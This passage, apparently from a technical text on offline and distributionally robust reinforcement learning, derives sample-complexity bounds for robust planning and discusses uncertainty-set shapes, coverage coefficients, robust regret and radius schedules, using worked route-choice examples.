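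The procedure works because the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2023) contrasts this with earlier uncertainty sets that limit only the average error over the whole dataset. Such a set links the adversary's choices in different states, and finding the best robust policy for it can be NP-hard.

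### The central bound

Let $\underline{V}^{\pi}$ be the worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ over the set, and $\pi_r$ the robust policy. If the set contains the true dynamics, then

$$V^{\pi_r} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\pi_r} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\pi^*}.$$

The left inequality holds because the true dynamics are among those the adversary could have chosen, so the truth can only be better than the worst case. The right one holds because $\pi_r$ has the best worst-case value of all policies, including the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Subtracting from $V^*$ gives

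$$V^* - V^{\pi_r} \;\le\; V^* - \underline{V}^{\pi^*}.$$

The robust agent therefore loses at most the difference between the optimal policy's true value and its worst-case value. The plug-in agent can also lose reward by overestimating the policy it chooses, which could be any of a huge number of policies. The robust agent does not overestimate its policy, so it can lose reward only by underestimating the optimal policy, which is fixed.

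The simulation lemma, applied as in the previous section, turns this error into a sum of the L1 radii $\psi(s,a)$ along the path of the optimal policy:

$$V^* - V^{\pi_r} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The expectation is over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits under the true dynamics, so the radii of other pairs do not appear in it. In the 20-state example of the previous section, guaranteeing a gap of 1 through the L1 radius took about 350,000 samples of each of 100 pairs, or 35 million in all. If the optimal policy visits only four of the states, 350,000 samples of its action in each of those four are enough, for a total of 1.4 million, even if the dataset contains nothing else.

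The robust agent falls short of any policy $\pi$ by at most $V^\pi - \underline{V}^\pi$, because the proof does not use the optimality of $\pi^*$. So if the log covers a decent policy but not the optimal one, the agent still does about as well as the decent policy.

The left inequality in the chain also makes the promised value a lower bound on the true return. The agent can compute this lower bound from its data, but it can't compute the bound on the gap, which depends on the unknown $V^*$ and $\pi^*$.

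### When caution costs and when it pays

In the two-route problem with $p = 0.6$, caution reduces reward. If exactly 60% of the logged trips are rewarded, the robust agent switches from the safe route to the uncertain one only after 185 trips, while the plug-in agent usually switches after a few. Real samples vary around 60%, so with 185 trips in the log, the robust agent picks the uncertain route in just over half of all datasets and the plug-in agent in 99.7%. The average gap is about 0.047 for the robust agent and 0.0003 for the plug-in agent.

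Suppose there are also 100 other routes, each of which gives a reward with probability 0.4. The log contains 1,000 trips on the good route and only five on each bad one.

A bad route pays on at least four of its five trips with probability 0.087, and the chance that none of the 100 does so is about 0.0001. In practically every dataset, some bad route has an observed rate of 0.8 or 1, above the good route's 0.6, and the plug-in agent picks it. In 64% of datasets, at least one bad route has paid all five times, and the agent expects to earn 1 per trip. It earns 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the oracle and 0.1 less than the safe route. More data on the good route would not help, because the agent's mistake is overestimating a bad route.

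The robust agent divides its 5% error rate among the 101 unknown probabilities, so the half-width is 0.91 for five trips and 0.064 for 1,000. Even a route that gave a reward on all five trips has a lower limit of 0.09, so the robust agent never takes a bad route. It takes the good route if more than 564 of the 1,000 trips gave a reward, which happens in 99% of datasets, and otherwise takes the safe route. Its average gap is about 0.001. When the observed rate is 0.6, its lower limit is 0.54 per trip and it earns 0.6.

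The robust agent's success depends on how the trips are distributed across routes. If the same 1,500 trips were spread evenly over the 101 routes, each would have about 15. The half-width would be 0.53, so no lower limit could reach 0.5, and the robust agent would stay on the safe route whatever the outcomes.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists summarise where the data lie in one number. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends on a pair,

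$$d^*(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the dataset. The *single-policy concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The single-policy concentrability coefficient is 1 if the optimal policy produced the data, and infinite if the data lack a state-action pair that this policy visits. For the single choice among 101 uncertain routes, it is the inverse of the good route's share of the trips, which is 1.5 for the lopsided log and 101 for the even one. Older theory required the data to cover every policy well, and the even log is better by that standard.

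*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a clipped coefficient, which replaces $d^*(s,a)$ with $1/S$ wherever $d^*(s,a)$ is larger. A state where the optimal policy spends half its time then needs only a $1/S$ share of the data instead of half. Clipping also corrects the comparison with a simulator. If the data are spread evenly over all $SA$ pairs, the clipped coefficient equals $A$, while the unclipped one can be as large as $SA$.

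The central bound now gives a rate. A pair on the optimal path has about $N\mu(s,a)$ of the $N$ samples, which is at least $N d^*(s,a)/C^*$. Its L1 radius is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $n$ is its number of samples, so the average radius along the path is at most of order

$$\sum_s d^*(s)\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N\,d^*(s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}}\,\sum_s\sqrt{d^*(s)} \;\le\; S\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}},$$

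because the $d^*(s)$ add up to 1 over $S$ states. Multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and solving for $N$ shows that a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $S^2C^*/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples. This is the simple simulator rate with $C^*$ in place of $A$.

### Two uncertainty sets

Wang and colleagues prove this rate for robust value iteration with an L1 ball. (They state it as total variation, which is half the L1 distance.) The total variation radius of a pair with $n$ samples is

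$$\min\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(SA/\delta)}{8n}}\right\},$$

and they show that the set then contains the true dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$. In very small problems the printed radius is too narrow for that. With two states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the set can miss the truth for at least one pair in about 14% of datasets.

The rate exceeds the best possible one by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, for the reasons the previous section gave for the simulator. Wang and colleagues therefore propose another set, which contains the distributions $q$ with

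$$\sum_{s'}\frac{\left(q(s') - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right)^2}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)} \;\le\; \frac{48}{n}\ln\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}.$$

The left-hand side is the *chi-square divergence*. Inside a chi-square ball of radius $R$, the adversary can lower the expected next value by at most $\sqrt{R\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the next state's value under $\hat P$. With $R$ of order $1/n$, the reduction is about as large as a Bernstein interval for the expected value. The ball does not have to contain the true dynamics, and it excludes them whenever a possible next state is missing from the data. Once the dataset is large enough, using this ball reduces the sample complexity to $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which matches the lower bound.

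Wang and colleagues describe the chi-square set as a subset of the total variation set. With the constants as printed, this is true only for problems with a few hundred states or more. In the 20-state example with 1,000 samples per pair, the total variation set has an L1 radius of 0.28, while the chi-square set can reach an L1 distance of about 1.

The chi-square set also fails in the lucky-route problem. If a bad route paid on all five of its trips, $\hat P$ gives no probability to the outcome without a reward, and the chi-square ball contains nothing but $\hat P$, however large its radius. The worst case for that route is then a reward of 1, and the robust agent picks it just as the plug-in agent does. In 64% of datasets there is such a route. The theorem is not wrong, because it applies only when the dataset has at least on the order of

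$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,S\,C^*\,\mu_{\min}^2}$$

samples, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero share of the data that any pair has. Each bad route has a share of 1 in 300, and the inverse square of that is 90,000, so a log of 1,500 trips is far too small.

This condition weakens the claim that only data along the optimal path matter. Suppose one useless action makes up one in 10,000 samples in a problem with 20 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C^* = 1.5$. Ignoring constants, the theorem then applies only above about 33 million samples, although its rate implies that 3 million are enough for a gap of 0.1. Deleting that action from the log would remove the problem.

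### The best possible rate

A robust backup can also be written as an ordinary one with a penalty:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)V(s') - b(s,a)\right\},$$

where $b(s,a)$ is the discounted amount by which the adversary lowers the expected next value. Much of the offline literature starts from the penalty and does without a set. Li and colleagues use one that is, up to a cap and a tiny extra term, the larger of

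$$\sqrt{\frac{cL\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2cL}{(1-\gamma)\,n},$$

where $L = \ln\left(N/((1-\gamma)\delta)\right)$ and the constant $c$ is 144 in their proof. The left expression is the chi-square penalty in another form. The right one still applies when the observed variance is zero, so it rules out the route that paid five times out of five.

With this penalty, the algorithm needs on the order of $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples for every gap up to the largest possible one, with no minimum dataset size. An earlier version of the algorithm split the data into a fresh batch for each pass of value iteration. Li and colleagues reuse all the samples in every pass and handle the resulting dependence with the replacement-state argument from the previous section. The rates in the table omit constants and logarithms, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient, clipped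 or not depending on the method.

| Method | Samples needed | With S = 20, C = 5, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust planning, total variation set | $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 20,000,000 |
| Penalty from Hoeffding's inequality | $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000,000 |
| Q-learning with penalties and variance reduction | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2) + SC/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon)$ | 1,100,000 |
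| Robust planning, chi-square set, large datasets only | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 100,000 |
| Penalty of Li and colleagues | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 100,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 100,000 |

Q-learning estimates values directly, without a model of the dynamics. For episodic problems whose dynamics change from step to step, the best rate is $H^4SC/\varepsilon^2$. One earlier method reached that rate only after about $H^9SC$ samples, or $10^{18}SC$ when $H = 100$.

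The two-route argument of the previous section explains the coverage factor in the lower bound. If only a share $1/C$ of $N$ logged trips took the uncertain route, the agent has $N/C$ relevant samples, and in one of the two worlds it loses at least $1/(16\sqrt{N/C})$ on average. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least $C/(256\varepsilon^2)$ trips. Li and colleagues prove the full version with a pair of MDPs. When the sample is too small to tell them apart, every method misses the target gap in at least one of them with probability at least 1/8.

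The upper bound on the number of samples can be far below $S^2A$, the number of transition probabilities in the MDP, so here too the agent can plan well with a poor estimate of the dynamics. For finite MDPs, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review from March, treats the question as settled and the dependence on coverage as tight. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends the analysis to average rewards. In that setting, the dataset must also cover transient states, which a policy visits only before reaching its long-run behaviour.

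The constants are as loose as those for the simulator. In the 20-state example with evenly spread data and a target gap of 0.1, the lower bound is about 400 samples in total and the upper bound is about $10^{15}$. The penalty is also much too cautious in practice. If it were applied to the two-route problem, where values lie between 0 and 1, the agent would need about 48,000 trips before it left the safe route, compared with 185 for the Hoeffding interval.

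Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two small problems, a random MDP with 30 states and 20 actions and a four-by-four grid in which the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They replanned after every 40 added samples and averaged the gap over ten runs. One kind of dataset contained all actions equally often, and in the other, half the samples used the optimal action and half used one randomly chosen action. Robust planning and the penalty method of Li and colleagues found the optimal policy at a similar speed. The plug-in agent was much slower and sometimes settled on a suboptimal policy. In the second kind of dataset, most actions never occur, so more samples cannot correct a wrong belief about them. With ten runs on two small problems, the experiment supports the ranking of the methods but not the predicted rates.

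### Promised and achieved values as the data grow

These theorems bound the gap at a given sample size. Ramani's *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (March 2026) studies what happens to the robust agent's promised and achieved values as the dataset keeps growing. The states and actions can be continuous, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as the demand for a product. The agent knows this dependence but not the distribution of the disturbance, which is the same for every state and action. Each observed disturbance is therefore informative about all states and actions, so the dataset does not need to cover them all.

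Ramani minimises cost instead of maximising reward, which reverses all the inequalities. The adversary raises the cost, and the promised value is an upper bound on the true cost.

If the radius shrinks to zero as the number of samples $N$ grows, both the promised cost and the cost that the robust policy achieves converge to the optimal cost, from every starting state and with probability 1. The theorem requires bounded, continuous costs and a distance under which nearby distributions give similar expectations, such as total variation, Kullback–Leibler or Wasserstein. A radius of zero also satisfies the condition on the radius and gives the plug-in policy, so convergence is not a reason to prefer the robust agent.

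*Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* (Ramani, 2023) shows that when the number of states and actions is finite, the robust policy is exactly optimal from some finite sample size onwards, again with probability 1. This result assumes that every state-action pair is sampled equally often. The achieved value then equals the optimal value, but the promised value keeps improving. In the two-route problem with an observed rate of 0.6, the agent earns 0.6 per trip after 1,000 trips, but its promised value is only 0.557.

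For continuous problems, Ramani bounds the speed of convergence. If the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ that contains the true distribution, then

$$\text{achieved cost} - \text{optimal cost} \;\le\; \text{promised cost} - \text{optimal cost} \;\le\; 2\Delta\epsilon.$$

The constant $\Delta$ depends on the discount factor, the largest cost, and how strongly the cost and the next state respond to small changes. If costs are between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the responses are no larger than the changes, $\Delta$ is 200. The largest possible gap is then 10, and the bound falls below it only if the radius is below 0.025.

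The guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks only as fast as the radius, which scales as $N^{-1/m}$ when the disturbance has $m \ge 3$ dimensions. The true gap may shrink faster, because the proof only bounds it by the error in the promised performance.

The robust agent's advantage is that its promise is reliable at every finite sample size. Ramani proves this with the argument used for the left inequality of the central bound. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 95%, the promise holds from all starting states at once with probability at least 95%.

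The plug-in agent's forecast has no such property, even in a problem with a single decision. The disturbance is a fair coin, but the agent does not know that it is fair. Action A costs 12 on tails and 2 on heads, so its expected cost is 7. Action B costs 8 on tails and 4 on heads, so its expected cost is 6, and it is optimal. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the observed tosses were heads, the plug-in agent estimates the costs as

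$$12 - 10\hat p \;\text{ for A}, \qquad 8 - 4\hat p \;\text{ for B}.$$

If $\hat p$ is at most 1/2, the agent picks B and forecasts at least its true cost of 6. If $\hat p$ is between 1/2 and 2/3, it still picks B but forecasts less than 6. At 2/3 the estimates for A and B tie, and above that the agent picks A, which costs 7, and forecasts less than 5.34. The forecast is therefore an upper bound on the true cost exactly when no more than half of the tosses are heads. The probability of this is 50% for every odd number of tosses. For even numbers it is 75% after two tosses, 69% after four and 54% after 100, and it keeps falling towards 50%, so the forecast is not valid with more than 75% confidence at any sample size.

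After 100 tosses, the plug-in agent picks the worse action in fewer than one dataset in 2,000. Its cost forecast is typically off by about 0.2, and it is too low about half the time because the estimate behind it is centred on the truth. The robust agent allows for error in the estimate. With a 95% Hoeffding interval and 50 heads in 100 tosses, it assumes that the chance of heads may be as low as 0.364 and forecasts a worst-case cost of 6.54. Its worst-case forecast is too low in only about 0.3% of datasets.

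None of these guarantees covers data from the wrong source, such as a simulator whose disturbances differ from the real ones. Ramani's bound for that case adds a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions, and more samples do not reduce that term. With $\Delta = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a distance of 0.005 is enough to raise the bound to the largest possible gap.

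## Uncertainty sets of fixed size and how to choose the size

In the previous sections, an uncertainty set represented what the agent didn't know about the environment that produced its data. Many papers on robust planning instead use the same formula to find a policy that still does well when the *deployment* environment, where the agent will finally act, differs from the *training* environment. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that wants a treatment plan but has only another hospital's records.

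More records reduce the uncertainty due to limited data, so a set that guards only against that uncertainty should shrink as records accumulate. But a set that guards against the difference between the two hospitals should keep its size, because more records do not make the hospitals more alike. The records contain no information about what that size should be, so it has to come from knowledge of the hospital that will use the plan.

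### A gap that stays open

Suppose the designer of the two-route agent fears that $p$ will change by up to 0.2 after training. The agent then plans with a total variation radius of 0.2, so the adversary may move up to 0.2 of probability. As the agent observes more training trips, its range for $p$ settles at 0.4 to 0.8 and stays there. The worst case on the uncertain route is 0.4, less than the 0.5 of the safe route, so the agent stays on the safe route forever. Its gap to the oracle is 0.1 on every trip, and its regret after a million trips is 100,000.

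More data can make this gap larger. The agent takes the uncertain route only if more than 70% of the observed trips yielded a reward, which happens by luck in 23% of datasets with nine trips and in 2% of datasets with 99. The last column of the table shows the gap in worst-case reward instead.

| Trips observed | Gap to the oracle | Gap to the best robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
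| 99 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| 999 | 0.100 | below $10^{-9}$ |

The agent gives up 0.1 to protect against a lower $p$. If $p$ falls to 0.4 at deployment, the agent earns 0.5 per trip, while the policy that was optimal in training earns 0.4. The agent earns more than that policy whenever $p$ falls below 0.5.

A robust agent loses reward only if its caution changes a decision. In Grand-Clément's problem with a good and a bad state, a radius of 0.2 lowers the better action's chance of reaching the good state from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other action's from 0.4 to 0.2. The agent still picks the better action, so its gap to the oracle is zero, even though its guaranteed value stays at 1.89 forever and the true value is 2.84.

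The same radius causes a larger loss when the horizon is long. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, with $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is worth 1.81. If the environment also contains a dead end without rewards, and the adversary can send the agent there with probability 0.2 at every step, waiting is worth only 0.19 in the worst case. The robust agent therefore takes the immediate reward and has a permanent gap of 0.81. A radius of 0.06 would be enough to cause the same mistake.

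### The gap to the best robust policy

An oracle for the training environment is the wrong benchmark for an agent that prepares for a different one. Theorists compare such an agent with the policy that has the best worst-case value over a set of the same size around the true training dynamics $P^*$. For a radius $\rho$ and a distance $d$, the *robust gap* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\rho^* - V_\rho^\pi, \qquad V_\rho^\pi = \min_{P:\; d(P,P^*)\le\rho} V_P^\pi ,$$

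where $V_P^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ under dynamics $P$ and $V_\rho^*$ is the largest $V_\rho^\pi$ that any policy achieves.

The robust gap closes because the learner's and the benchmark's uncertainty sets have the same radius and differ only in their centres. Suppose the estimated distribution is a total variation distance of 0.01 from the true one. Every distribution in the set around the estimate is then within 0.01 of some distribution in the set around the true one. The worst-case expected next value therefore differs between the two sets by at most 0.01 times the range of the values, whether the radius is 0.05 or 0.5. Yang and colleagues split the robust gap into the same three differences that bounded the plug-in policy's gap, with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones. This bounds the robust gap by twice the largest error in any policy's worst-case value. They also prove that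 the learned robust value approaches the true one at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and that its error is approximately normal in large samples, so an experimenter can compute a confidence interval for the true robust value.

### How many samples the robust benchmark takes

Early sample complexities made robust learning look very expensive. One bound for Kullback–Leibler (KL) balls grew exponentially with the effective horizon, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ means a factor of about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$. Yang and colleagues replaced it with polynomial bounds for L1, chi-square and KL balls. For an L1 ball of radius $\rho$, their bound is of order

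$$\frac{S^2A\,(2+\rho)^2}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If the adversary has a single budget per state to divide among the actions, the best robust policy may have to randomise, and the bound gains another factor of $A$. The formula grows without limit as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, although a set of radius zero is just ordinary learning. That growth came from the proof and not from the problem.

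Later results show that the shape of the set matters more than whether to be robust. The table gives each set the radius that raises a bad outcome's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the two-route problem, and then applies the same radius to rarer outcomes. The last column compares the sample complexity with that of ordinary learning at $\gamma = 0.99$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the KL ball, it assumes the smallest positive transition probability is 0.01.

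| Set | Radius | Worst case for 0.4 | Worst case for 0.01 | Worst case for 0 | Samples relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chi-square | 0.167 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 9 to 117 |
| KL | 0.081 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | 9 to 86 |

The first two rows follow from bounds by Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. For total variation, the number of samples is of order

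$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\frac1\rho\right\},$$

and their lower bound matches it up to logarithms. Robust learning with this set is never harder than ordinary learning, and it becomes easier once $\rho$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at each step, wherever it is, so a good starting position loses its advantage after about $1/\rho$ steps. With $\rho = 0.2$ that is 5 steps instead of 100, and a mistake has less time to add up. This is the same short-sightedness that made the agent refuse to wait for the larger reward. The robust policy is easier to learn partly because it aims at less.

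Chi-square sets can require many more samples. Shi and colleagues prove that at a radius of about 1, the learner needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which is a hundred times the ordinary number at $\gamma = 0.99$. One reason is that the adversary multiplies the probabilities of rare outcomes, which also multiplies the errors in their estimates. In the table's example, if the estimate for an outcome with probability 0.01 is too low by 0.001, the worst-case probability is too low by about 0.003. With a total variation ball, the error would stay at 0.001. The upper and lower bounds for chi-square sets still differ by a power of the effective horizon at most radii.

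The November 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues covers KL balls of every radius. The ordinary rate of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ holds when the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the smallest positive transition probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the radius must therefore be below 0.0001, which lets a transition probability of 0.6 vary only between 0.593 and 0.607. A set this small offers little protection against a changed environment, but a set that shrinks with the data will eventually become this small.

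At the other extreme, a radius of at least $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, lets the adversary put all the probability on the worst next state that can occur. The agent then needs to know only which next states are possible, which takes on the order of $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, regardless of $\varepsilon$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the threshold radius is 4.6, and 300 samples of a state-action pair have a 95% chance of revealing a next state of that probability. Between the two extremes, the upper and lower bounds of Wang and colleagues do not always match. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a radius of 0.01, they differ by a factor of about 10 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and about 1,000 if it is 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

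### Learning by acting in the training environment

All these results assume a simulator. An agent that gathers its own training data may never reach the states that matter in the worst case. Its *robust regret* is the sum of the robust gaps of the policies it uses:

$$\text{Regret}_\rho(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_\rho^* - V_\rho^{\pi_k}\right).$$

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with total variation sets in which this regret grows in proportion to $K$ for every algorithm. The example has a good state with reward 1 per step and a bad state with reward 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves in training. In the bad state, one action is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, but the agent does not know which.

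Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the radius is 0.2. The adversary moves the agent to the bad state with probability 0.2, and choosing the wrong action there lowers the expected reward by 0.6. The agent has no data on the bad state, so it can only guess. In at least one of the two possible worlds, its robust regret is at least 0.06 per episode, however many episodes it trains for, although its ordinary gap in the training environment is zero from the first episode. A simulator would remove the problem, because the agent could sample the bad state directly.

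Lu and colleagues call this the curse of *support shift*, and they give a condition that avoids it for total variation sets. If the best robust value is zero in some state, the adversary does most damage by sending the agent there, where no decision can help. The agent then needs no data about that state, and the robust regret of their algorithm grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\,H^2SAK}.$$

When $\rho = 0$, this is the ordinary online rate, and a larger radius lowers it, as it does with a simulator. For problems where $d$ known features of each state and action describe the dynamics, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, Wang and Xu) obtains an average robust gap of order $dH\min\{1/\rho, H\}/\sqrt K$.

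Chi-square and KL balls never give probability to a transition that is impossible in training, but they can make a rare state common. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this with the *supremal visitation ratio* $C$. It is the largest factor by which the worst-case dynamics raise the probability of visiting any state, over all policies and steps. Their regret bounds grow like $\sqrt{CK}$, and so does their lower bound:

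| Set | Main term of the regret |
|---|---|
| Total variation | $H^2\sqrt{C\,S^3AK}$ |
| Chi-square | $(1+\sqrt\rho)\,H^2\sqrt{C\,S^3AK}$ |
| KL | $\left(1 + \frac{H\sqrt S}{\rho\,p_{\min}}\right)H\sqrt{C\,SAK}$ |

The radius also affects $C$, because a larger set lets the adversary shift more probability. In the hardest cases, $C$ is exponentially large, and so is the number of episodes an agent needs.

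Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, claim to do without $C$. Their algorithm builds confidence intervals around the robust value instead of the dynamics and chooses actions using their upper ends. They state a regret of $\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK}$ for chi-square sets, with no condition on how often the agent visits each state. Their bound for KL sets contains the factor $e^{H^2}$, which is about $10^{43}$ in a ten-step problem. The longer version of the paper, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025), argues that chi-square and KL sets "are not affected by rarely visited states".

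A chain of coin flips is a counterexample to the chi-square bound. At each of 100 steps, a fair coin decides whether the agent continues or moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that reaches the end chooses between two actions, which lead to a final reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, but it does not know which is which. A chi-square radius of 1 lets the adversary make either outcome of a fair coin certain, since $0.5 + \sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 1$. In the worst case, the agent always reaches the final choice, and the adversary lowers the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, so the wrong action loses 0.2 in expected reward. In training, the agent reaches the choice on average once in $2^{100}$ episodes, and until then it can only guess. After $10^{30}$ episodes it still has a 45% chance of never having reached it, so its expected regret is above $10^{28}$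 for at least one of the two ways to assign the probabilities to the actions. The claimed bound gives about $10^{20}$ before constants and logarithms, and the discrepancy grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The visitation ratio of He and colleagues is $2^{100}$ here, so the example does not contradict a bound that includes this ratio.

The algorithm may still be useful. In a gambling game and a frozen-lake grid, it had lower robust regret, averaged over ten runs, than both the algorithm of He and colleagues and a non-robust learner. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to large state spaces and assumes that the worst case never leads to states that are impossible in training. The coin-flip chain satisfies this assumption, so the assumption does not remove the difficulty.

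To test whether robustness helps, He and colleagues also trained agents in a three-step problem and evaluated them in versions with increasingly altered dynamics. The non-robust agent's reward dropped sharply as the alteration grew, and when the alteration level exceeded 0.6, every robust agent did better than the non-robust one.

### How fast a radius should shrink

If the agent is deployed in the environment it trained in, the set should guard only against the agent's ignorance of the dynamics, so its radius should shrink to zero as data accumulates. In the two-route problem, suppose the agent observes the uncertain route once per round and subtracts the radius from the observed rate. The table shows how long the agent stays on the safe route when the observed rate is 0.6, and how often its lower limit for the uncertain route is below 0.6.

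| Radius after $n$ trips | Trips before it leaves the safe route | Limit valid after 100 trips | Limit valid after 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| $n^{-1}$ | 10 | 62% | 51% |

The random error of the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A radius that shrinks more slowly keeps the agent cautious long after it has enough data. A radius that shrinks faster soon becomes negligible next to the error, so the lower limit is too high about half the time. Only a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the reliability roughly constant. KL and chi-square radii should instead shrink like $1/n$, because these divergences grow with the square of the difference between two distributions.

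Shrinking the radius quickly also removes the protection against bad routes that look good by luck. In the log with one good route and 100 bad ones, at least one bad route has often succeeded on all five of its trips. With a radius of $1/n$, its lower limit is 0.8, so the agent prefers it to the good route, whose lower limit is 0.6. With a radius of $1/\sqrt n$, the limits are 0.55 for the bad route and 0.57 for the good one, so the agent chooses the good route by only a narrow margin. The constant that multiplies the radius therefore matters too, and it should grow slowly with the number of actions that could look good by luck.

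By Ramani's theorem, any radius that goes to zero eventually closes the gap. Until then, the radius determines how reliable the promised value is and how much data an action needs before the agent will trust it.

For those purposes the set can be much smaller than a full confidence set, like the value-shaped sets described earlier. For an action with 100 possible next states, 1,000 samples and a 5% error rate, a total variation ball that contains the true distribution lets the adversary lower the expected next value about five times as much as Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single value function fixed in advance.

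### A worked schedule

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner who makes the same kind of decision every round, such as routing a vehicle fleet. After each round, the planner sees which of finitely many scenarios occurred, whatever the decision was. The planner starts with the set of all distributions over these scenarios and tightens it after every observation.

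The set has to be valid in every round, so Aigner and colleagues divide the error rate $\delta$ among the rounds in shares proportional to $1/t^2$, as described earlier:

$$\delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

The set contains the distributions whose Euclidean distance from the observed frequencies is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\delta_t)}{t}},$$

where $S$ is the number of scenarios. They also offer separate intervals for each scenario, with half-width $z/(2\sqrt t)$, where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta_t/2$. The intervals are narrower, but their guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. For the two-route problem with $\delta = 0.05$, the half-widths for $p$ are:

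| Round $t$ | Euclidean ball | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no restriction | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.032 |

If the observed rate is 0.6, the agent takes the uncertain route after about 4,200 rounds with the ball and 740 with the intervals. With a Hoeffding interval that has to hold only once, it would do so after 185. Most of the ball's delay is avoidable, since a Hoeffding interval with the same $\delta_t$ would need about 890 rounds.

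With more scenarios, the ball becomes far too large. For 100 scenarios and 1,000 rounds its radius is 1.90, but no two distributions are more than 1.41 apart, so the data have excluded nothing. Aigner and colleagues state a third formula for sets that use a measure of similarity between scenarios. If each scenario counts as similar only to itself, that formula describes the same kind of ball with a radius of

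$$\frac{2+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta_t)}}{\sqrt t},$$

which is 0.25 and does not depend on the number of scenarios. The planner can therefore have the same guarantee with a radius almost eight times smaller.

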